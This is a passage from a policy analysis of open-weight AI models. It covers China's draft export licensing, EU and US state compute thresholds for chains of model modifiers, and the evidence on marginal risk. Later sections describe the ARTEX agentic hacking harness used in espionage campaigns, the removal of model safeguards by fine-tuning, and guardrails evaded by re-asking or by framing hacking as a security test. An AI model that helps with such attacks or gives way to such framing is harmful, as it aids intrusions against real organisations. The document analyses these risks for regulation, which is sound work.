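or 175 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A parameter count therefore suits Chinese models better, but developers can design around it. GLM-5.4 has well under half the limit, and Z.ai says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters.

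The ranking test, the vaguest of the three, might still cover a model like that. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and leaderboards often disagree. A model could qualify through heavy use or efficient training without being especially powerful. The test uses a model's ranking at the time of export, so a model could need a licence in March but not in June because rivals had overtaken it. The advantage of a ranking is that it doesn't go out of date as models improve.

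The draft can also cover a model of any size because of its training data. Models offered as services and trained on what China classes as "important data" would need a licence, with some exceptions, and those trained on "core data" could not be exported at all.

### What developers must do now

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the list as a proposal. No final text seems to have appeared by early December.

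The registration duty, however, took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final list replaces it, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must also register exports already under way. Companies must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). ChinaTalk found no similar duty in earlier revisions of the list and thinks Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license.

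Registration has not stopped open releases. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The announcement came within a week of the new registration requirement and was probably meant to reassure.

The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it wouldn't apply to Kimi K3's published weights. For a restricted model that is not yet public, the treatment would depend on how it goes abroad:

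| Route | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through an API, app or website | No licence |
| A lightweight version runs on the customer's own device | No licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| A foreign company receives the weights to run itself | Licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |

The ministry's criterion is whether restricted technology itself moves from China to another country, which API access doesn't involve. Washington took the opposite approach in its June letter to Anthropic, which stopped foreigners from using the models even though the weights stayed on servers the company controlled.

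谢 and 黄 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the ministry says open releases will in practice go ahead as soon as the developer files. Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts that the meaning of this promise is clear yet. He also expects the new requirements to delay or prevent some partnerships with foreign cloud companies, Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Such partnerships matter even for published models. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and a similar agreement for a future model might need Beijing's approval.

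The Chinese law firm JT&N cautions in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that companies can't yet treat automatic licensing as an exemption, because it is still only in the draft. Until the list is final, a developer with a large model almost ready has a reason to publish it early, because the draft wouldn't restrict anything already public.

### Security, intellectual property or bargaining

The ministry gives security as its main reason. It warns that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack infrastructure and government systems, and the draft would ban exports of such technology outright. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Chinese developers have also started to remove some hacking abilities from models before release. Security explains the proposed ban well but the model licences less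 well, because criminals benefit most from weights that anyone can download, and the draft gives that kind of export one of the easiest routes.

ChinaTalk therefore sees the rules on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. This explains why the draft covers source code and training methods, which Chinese companies usually keep private even when they publish weights. It also explains the draft's attention to foreign takeovers. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing used a security review to reverse the deal. The new rules would let Beijing block a similar sale through export control. Automatic licences for open release are still hard to explain this way, unless Beijing values worldwide use of Chinese models more than the secrets in their weights.

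Under the third explanation, Beijing wants something to bargain with. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the list has mostly covered technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing. In 2020 China added algorithms to it after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, and Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura considers the new draft "more than routine maintenance", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Sharma's analysis of Chinese influence abroad suggests that the leverage would come from countries that build on Chinese models, which can keep the weights they have but depend on China for the next release.

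UDN's *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, goes further and presents the draft as retaliation for American chip controls. The ministry says the draft is routine and aimed at no country. That denial is weak evidence on its own, but Beijing usually retaliates openly. On 5 August, for example, it announced five countermeasures against the United States and named the American actions that prompted them, as CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) records.

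The evidence suggests that China is more likely holding licensing in reserve as bargaining power than retaliating. A licensing system does China little harm as long as it approves every open release, and officials can slow approvals later without passing a new rule. They have handled minerals similarly. In November, China extended its suspension of controls on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

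### Which steps answered the other side

Few of these steps were clearly responses to the other country's actions, although the sequence looks like a tit-for-tat exchange. The June letter restricted an American company's models, and no Chinese measure is known to have prompted it. The debate about banning Chinese models was a response to Chinese releases, especially Kimi K3, and the defences against distillation were a response to what American companies believed their Chinese rivals were doing.

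The November chip rule came a month after Announcement 48 but probably wasn't a reply to it. Commerce had been planning new chip rules since it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, and an official told Congress in July that action was coming.

China's foreign ministry condemned the chip rule as economic coercion and promised to do "what is necessary", according to Rediff's *Ahead of Trump visit, China slams US curbs on chips*. A week later, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of its mineral controls rather than escalating.

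Beijing's draft imitates American rules most clearly in its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the Biden administration used in 2023 and again in the AI Diffusion Rule. The ministry says it consulted international practice. The Diffusion Rule exempted open weights altogether, however, while the Chinese draft would require their developers to ask permission first.

### Whether China would always release

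Announcement 48 weakens, but doesn't refute, the assumption that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models. Beijing now claims the right to license the release of those models, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of unconditional openness. But it promises to approve open releases automatically, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have published models since the announcement.

The draft makes Chinese restraint somewhat more likely, but nothing in it suggests that the probability has passed one half. In the two-country game, that is the point at which a government that puts safety first should restrict its own companies' releases.

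Alibaba's decisions to withhold weights are weaker evidence of government restraint than they seem. It launched Qwen4-Max without weights in November, a month after the draft, but it had already kept a flagship model closed by April. Webster attributes the earlier decision to business reasons, since DeepSeek and Moonshot kept publishing weights.

Chinese substitutes are therefore least certain among the largest models, where the argument for American openness was already weakest. Chinese labs will probably keep releasing models below two trillion parameters, though one that ranks in the top ten might need a licence. American chip rules may delay the next flagships longer than Chinese licensing does. GLM-5.5 faces both, because its planned size of roughly three trillion parameters exceeds the Chinese limit. If the list is final by the time Z.ai wants to publish the weights, the ministry will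 have to decide whether to approve them as quickly as it has promised.

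## How existing laws treat open models and their derivatives

China's draft applies when technology leaves the country. The European Union and three American states instead place duties on developers. Assigning those duties is fairly simple for a closed model, because one company trains it, controls it and sells access to it. A published model may have passed through several companies by the time someone uses it, so each law needs a rule for deciding which of them is responsible.

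### The European line at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. This is usually the company that develops the model and supplies it in the EU under its own name, whether or not it charges. If a developer uploads a model to Hugging Face, the provider is the developer, not Hugging Face. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Models that can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, don't count.

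Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider outside the EU needs a representative there.

Providers of open models are exempt from the documentation duties and need not appoint a representative. The reasoning is that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about training data, so providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data.

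A developer loses the exemption if its licence limits use to research or requires large users to get a separate licence. Ergo and Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because Amazon limits who may resell Ergo and Moonshot requires separate agreements from large companies that host Kimi K3.

The exemption also ends once a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. To contest the classification, the provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not that its safeguards make it harmless. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

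Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, so Meta has these duties even though the model's weights are open. Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before the rules took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change. Its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only what it changed.

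The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a large modification to its model will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, such as cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. But only providers of systemic-risk models have to assess these risks, so nobody has to if the base model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

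Cursor's Composer 2 would be one of the exceptional cases. Cursor added three times the compute of its Kimi base, and the total is probably above 10^25 FLOP. If Cursor supplies the model in the EU, it is the provider and the Act presumes systemic risk, although Cursor could argue that a coding-only model is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

The guidelines are less clear about a modifier whose additional training takes a smaller model past 10^25 FLOP. Their section on modifiers and systemic risk covers only base models that were already in the systemic-risk class. If the modifier uses more than a third of the base model's training compute, the general rules seem to apply. The modifier is then a provider, and under an annex to the guidelines, the compute behind the inherited weights counts towards the total. A modifier that uses less than a third is not a provider, so under this test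 it has no duties even if the total passes the threshold.

An earlier draft would have closed this gap. The *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), by the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, included a separate condition for smaller base models. Anyone modifying such a model would have had systemic-risk duties if the combined compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP and they knew, or should have known, how much compute the base model had used. The AI Office explained that without this condition, nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risk. The final guidelines omit it.

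### Three firms and one model

Suppose Firm A publishes a model under a standard open-source licence. Firm B trains it further and publishes the result, and Firm C does the same with Firm B's model. All three supply their models in the EU.

| Firm | Compute added (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) | Addition as a share of the model it started from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | – |
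| B | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 | 30% |
| C | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.37 × 10^25 | 31.7% |

Firm A is a provider, but its model is below the systemic-risk threshold. It must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data.

Firm B trains Firm A's model further, taking its total training compute past 10^25 FLOP. The Act should therefore presume that the new model poses systemic risk. But Firm B isn't its provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and Firm A isn't either, because Firm B wasn't acting on its behalf. The model appears to belong in the strictest class, with no one required to assess it.

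Firm C's position depends on what "the original model" means. If it means the model Firm C downloaded, Firm C added 31.7% to its training compute and has no duties. If it means Firm A's model, the addition is 3.3/8, or 41%, and Firm C is the provider of a model trained with a total of 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP. Firm C would then have the full set of systemic-risk duties. The guidelines contain no rule for models that several firms modify in turn. The first reading seems more natural because Firm C modified Firm B's model, but it leaves nobody responsible for the systemic risk.

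Measurement errors could also change the outcome. The European Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30%, so Firm A's reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could really be 5.6 × 10^24. Firm B's addition would then be 43%.

Under the AI Office's draft, Firm B would have had to assess the whole model, including the part that Firm A trained. Firm C would have been almost exactly at the draft's threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for modifying a systemic-risk model.

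In principle the gap can grow. If ten firms in turn each added 33% to the compute, the total would rise about seventeenfold, from 8 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, without any of them becoming a provider. But few companies make additions that large, and one that does may go well past a third, as Cursor did. The Commission could also decide that a smaller modification was significant, since the one-third test is only indicative. The guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

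### How three American states count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, interprets this as cumulative compute.

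But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet that standard. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total passes 10^26, so the new model is a frontier model, but on a strict reading neither company is a frontier developer because neither used that much computing power itself. A broader reading would count the original run toward the second company's total, because the counting rule includes it. The statute's wording supports either reading, so California may have the same gap as the EU.

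SB 53 has no exemption for open models. A developer "deploys" a model when it lets others use, modify or copy it, which includes publishing the weights. It must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

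The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't defend a dangerous answer by pointing to an older open model that gives the same one. This is stricter than a marginal-risk test, which would compare the new model with everything already available.

Other parts of the law fit closed models better. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but they have no comparable duty for published ones. They must report unauthorised changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury, but an open licence authorises changes in advance. They must report other critical incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but a developer that can't see who is running its model may never discover one.

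New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follow California's law. New York's original text also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but an amendment removed that provision. Companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

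Both states give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that these developers must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years. It is hard to say when the life of a published model ends, because people can keep running their copies after the developer abandons it.

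None of the three laws would cover Firm C's model, whose compute is only about a seventh of their threshold. They also seem to exclude every Chinese open model released by 20 October 2026, since ChinaTalk found none estimated to have reached that threshold. Congress may replace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would set a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

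### SB 1047 and its derivatives

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated derivatives directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered their "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and lightly fine-tuned copies. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that these derivatives didn't enable catastrophic harm.

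A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it. That compute threshold is 30% of the operations used to train a base model at exactly 10^26, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for a base model at 10^27. A fixed threshold therefore becomes a smaller share of the base model's compute as models grow, while the EU's threshold rises with the base model.

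SB 1047 assigned responsibility for modified models more clearly than the laws that followed it. The original developer was responsible for a modified model unless the modification exceeded a set threshold, in which case the modifier was. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill listed the removal of safeguards among the modifications it covered. This would have been a heavy burden for developers of open models, who would have had to guard against changes by people they couldn't identify or stop. SB 53 dropped the category of derivatives.

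The bill would not have helped with the three firms. Its fine-tuning threshold applied only to models that were already covered, and Firm A's model was far too small to be covered.

### Proposals to repair the count

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed several repairs to the counting rules in the AI Act and in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Their 15% rule for fine-tuning would include the additions by Firms B and C. But firms could still avoid the rule by keeping each addition below 15%. Two firms that each added 14% to Firm A's model would also bring it to about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. Only a rule that counts every addition, or compares the total with the last model assessed, would prevent this.

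For models built by distillation and similar kinds of reuse, they suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to ten times. A regulator could then treat a student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP as if it had used 2 × 10^25. The European Commission's guidelines, which came a few months later, instead leave out the compute used to train the teacher. They do count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, even if the developer then discards some of that data.

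Such corrections would be rough. Model expansion, for example, saves an estimated 20% to 76% of compute. If a company used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model this way, the equivalent without expansion would be about 6 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (5/0.8 to 5/0.24, in units of 10^24). The model could fall on either side of the European threshold, depending on which estimate the regulator used.

They also want regulators to consider the computation a model uses when it answers. The developer of a closed model can at least limit this, but the developer of an open model couldn't calculate it before release because it doesn't know how much computation users will use for each answer.

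### Whether compute predicts danger

Critics also object that compute predicts danger poorly, which better counting would not fix. Sara Hooker, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, points out that many methods greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that a threshold encourages developers to stay just under it without making their models less dangerous. Newsom raised a similar objection in his veto message, asking whether the law should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks".

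Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's training-compute threshold, but Kimi K2.5, which is newer and more useful, probably does not. If the threshold is meant to identify the most capable open models, it works badly when comparing models from different generations.

A fixed compute threshold also catches more models as training budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. It also examined a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year. That would be easier for regulators to manage, but it suits open models poorly, because a published model would eventually fall out of scope as training runs grew, even though anyone could still download it.

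These laws still use compute mainly because it is practical. A developer can estimate it before training begins, while dangerous abilities may become apparent only after testing. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present. Compute is defensible as a first filter for deciding whose models need testing. It is a much weaker way to decide which company in a chain of developers is responsible, because a small amount of added compute can change a model's behavior more than a large amount.

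### Who falls outside the rules

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who supplies a model in the EU, including foreign developers. But the developer of an open model below the systemic-risk threshold needs no European representative, and a fine may be hard to collect from a company with no business in Europe. A developer can also clearly exclude the EU in its terms. If a European company then builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the provider and must document a model it didn't train and may know little about. New York's law has a similar reach, covering models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

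Existing laws are harder to apply to anonymous modifiers. Someone can remove a model's refusals with far less than a third of the original compute and upload the result under a pseudonym. The AI Act also applies only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so it may not cover hobbyists. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the model for a crime, but by then the modified weights may have spread widely.

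The guidelines set fixed thresholds for a modifier that can't find out or estimate the compute of its base model. If the base model poses systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider when its modification uses a third of 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. If Firm B had been unable to estimate Firm A's compute, its addition would have been 72 times the lower threshold. Firm B would have been a provider because it lacked information, but it still couldn't have said whether its model had passed 10^25 FLOP.

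People who use an open model may often not know which other models shaped it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, a page describing the model. But developers rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had shaped theirs through distillation or generated data, and the more popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones.

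The hardest case is a dangerous model below every threshold, such as an old one that light fine-tuning has turned into a strong reasoner. In Europe the Commission could designate such a model, but it would have to notice it first, and someone would have to count as its provider. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, the law requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. The stated purpose of these updates is to keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier", so they are unlikely to extend it to older or smaller ones.

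## The argument for separate rules, premise by premise

A dangerous open model can fall below every threshold in current law. That doesn't yet show that open models need rules of their own, because legislators could adjust the thresholds or rely on laws that punish misuse. The argument for separate rules needs five premises:

1. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
2. Reuse can carry a model past a dangerous level without anyone being accountable for the result.
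3. Open release adds enough harm to matter, compared with what people could do anyway.
4. Criminal law, ordinary security and the defensive use of AI won't keep that harm within acceptable limits.
5. Some workable mechanism would do more good than harm.

The fifth premise depends on the details of particular mechanisms. The first four don't, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Release cannot be undone

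Both sides accept the first premise. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, concedes that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. More than two hundred companies and organisations, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed the letter in July 2026.

Something similar happened in October 2026 with ARTEX, a hacking harness. The program gives a language model a command shell, a shared record of its findings and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. Its code is as easy to copy as model weights are. The developer withdrew it because criminals and spies were misusing it, but copies kept circulating, along with a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

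Irreversibility alone doesn't justify a rule, since nobody can recall a scientific paper either. It matters when people are unsure whether a model is dangerous, because they can end a delay but not a release. Suppose a model has a probability p of being dangerous and would then cause harm H. Further testing would take m months and reveal the danger with probability d, and each month of public access is worth b. Leaving aside what people lose if the model then stays private, the delay is worthwhile when

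p × d × H > m × b

If p is 1%, d is one half and H is $10 billion, testing prevents an expected $50 million of harm. With a monthly benefit of $20 million, that justifies a delay of up to two and a half months. But if the tests can't detect the danger, d is close to zero and the delay only gives defenders more time. That is a real possibility, because people keep finding new ways to train old models.

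Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. Brookings warns that if a few closed developers dominate, they may capture their regulators and keep new competitors out. A government that lifted its restrictions after five years might find few open developers left.

### Reuse and accountability

The second premise combines a legal claim with a factual one. The legal claim is well supported, since three companies in Europe could train the same model one after another, taking it past the systemic-risk threshold, without any of them clearly having to assess it. The factual claim, that reuse makes models dangerous, covers two different things.

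Reuse can expose abilities that a model already has. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change. The original developer can anticipate much of this by testing the model without its refusals.

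Reuse can also add abilities, which are harder to anticipate. Composer 2 shows that a company can add a lot of coding skill to an open base. There is much less evidence that anyone has made a harmless model dangerous this way. The 2026 attack reports name DeepSeek's own models rather than derivatives with new skills, and when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, the model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

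Responsibility is also shared with people outside the chain of models. In the ARTEX attacks, one company made the model, a Chinese engineer made the harness, and other people chose the victims. The engineer denied responsibility for crimes committed with his tool, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. A new rule could hold a company like Cursor responsible for its derivative model, but it would do little about anonymous modifiers.

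### Measuring marginal risk

The third premise is about marginal risk, the expected harm with an open release minus the expected harm without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, shows what risk open models add, considers how easily society can defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had left out some of the steps, so the research was too incomplete to show how much risk open models added.

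The US agency NTIA came to a similar view in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

That same month, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reported no compelling evidence that any major company had published a model it clearly shouldn't have. The group, who came from AI companies, universities and civil society, called this judgement tentative and thought some future models would warrant "precautionary friction", such as a gradual release. They also noted that the judgement depends on the baseline, and that people disagree about which one to use.

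Results from 2026 show how much the baseline matters. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on 41 vulnerabilities in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Baseline | What K3 adds |
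|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public | 7.8 points |
| No AI model at all | 32.2 points |
| Leading American models without their safeguards | Nothing |

The last baseline is unrealistic for most attackers because the institutes switched off safeguards that are active in the public versions. K3 helped with attacks without resistance.

If a regulator always compares a new model with the last open one, it can approve a series of small steps that add up to a large one. Five more steps of 7.8 points would take open models to about 71%, close to where the American models were in July. If the regulator ignores the older open models, it may restrict a release that gives attackers almost nothing new. The previous open model is the right baseline for a decision about one release. A standing rule also affects every later release, so its baseline should be all the models that people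 would publish without the rule.

K3's benchmark score doesn't measure actual harm, and it doesn't show an important limit. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious level of attack, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access, though their simulated network had no active defenders.

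AISI met few obstacles when it tested other open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, so the testers asked again. V4 Pro was also cheap. At the developers' own prices, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Assessments of marginal risk should include price, because a cheaper model lets an attacker try more targets.

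### The attacks of autumn 2026

The best-documented case is a spying campaign by a China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks using ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Over 11 days from 17 October, one ARTEX controller targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). These included foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. A person gave instructions in Chinese when the agents reached a decision point.

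CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations' networks, where the group installed a backdoor or searched for passwords. It also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), that figure includes intrusions the company inferred with only moderate confidence.

In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates in AISI's tests, that would cost roughly $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus. If all 200 targets had needed as many tokens, the totals would be about $3,300 and $238,000. A national spy agency could afford either, but the difference would matter to most criminals. These estimates are rough because the attackers may have used another DeepSeek model and a different mix of tokens.

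An FBI alert in November reported that Chinese models were the most common choice on the ARTEX installations investigators had analysed. DeepSeek's small Flash models dominated because they were capable and cheap, and showed no visible guardrails when the user described the work as a security test. The FBI also linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

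It is harder to say how much of this depended on published weights. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API, and it is unclear whether Vapor Panda used that or a downloaded copy. At least some ARTEX users relied on hosted models. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon found a campaign that stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys. Nobody needs a stolen key to run weights on their own machine. A ban on publishing weights would not by itself have stopped people using DeepSeek's own service.

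Open weights limit what a later crackdown could achieve. If DeepSeek tightened controls on its service and banned suspicious accounts, the attackers could switch to a downloaded copy of the same model.

The baseline also includes closed models. ARTEX can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, saw one Chinese group use Claude Code inside a technology company's network. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said hackers want Western models but need much more effort to get around their guardrails. Without DeepSeek, many of these attackers would still have had AI, though they would probably have been slower or paid more.

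TeamT5 also found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the researchers couldn't always identify the model, so it doesn't show how many attacks open weights caused. Even so, the third premise is much better supported for hacking than it was in 2024. Attackers use open-weight models at scale, though nobody has measured how much harm keeping the weights private would prevent.

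### Biology

The biological evidence is less direct, and it predates the open models of 2026. Özcan and colleagues compare a report by the US National Academies on specialised tools, such as those for designing proteins, with one by the research institute RAND on general language models. RAND warned that the general models were quickly approaching experts' performance in biology. The National Academies were less alarmed, and found that the specialised tools couldn't produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. Both concluded that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise.

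One way to update them is to reason from closed models. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July an updated DeepSeek-R1, with public weights, scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. But a model can be better at mathematics and coding without being better at helping someone grow viruses, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's measures of risk.

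OpenAI's biology test of gpt-oss is more direct, but its reassuring result applies only to a model much weaker than K3. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, offered an informed expectation rather than a measurement when, according to Ding and Anderson, he said in November 2026 that models' cyber ability "and soon the bio ability" would reach a point where real harm was possible.

Better evidence would come from a trial in which some people attempt laboratory work with a current open model and others with only the internet. In biology, the third premise is still mostly a forecast, but the possible harm is so large that even a small increase in its probability could matter.

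### Whether existing defences are enough

Criminal law deters people the police can identify and arrest. Spies working from another country have little to fear from the courts of the countries they attack. Punishment also comes after the harm, which is more acceptable for data theft than for an epidemic.

Basic security would have prevented some of the worst intrusions. Help Net Security reports that at a Greek government body, Vapor Panda used keys from a directory exported in 2022, and that the organisation had probably never changed them. A DeepSeek-powered agent tried to exploit three known software flaws by itself and failed each time because the targets required a login or had disabled automatic login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that its operator then took over manually and stole some data, but did not fully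 compromise any of the intended targets.

Speed is a greater problem for defenders. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a human hacker typed up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Another China-linked group using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target, so a security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late.

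Defenders can also use AI. Brookings cites Hugging Face, which turned to GLM when closed models' guardrails hindered it. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'.

Closed developers could fix part of this by verifying defenders and relaxing the guardrails for them. Anthropic already gives selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model for defensive work, months before attackers can download anything similar. But a small hospital, or a company in a country on bad terms with the US government, may never be given access.

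Defence is harder in biology, because nobody can patch a human body the way a company patches a server. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help no matter which model an attacker had used, but if screening failed, developing a vaccine could take months.

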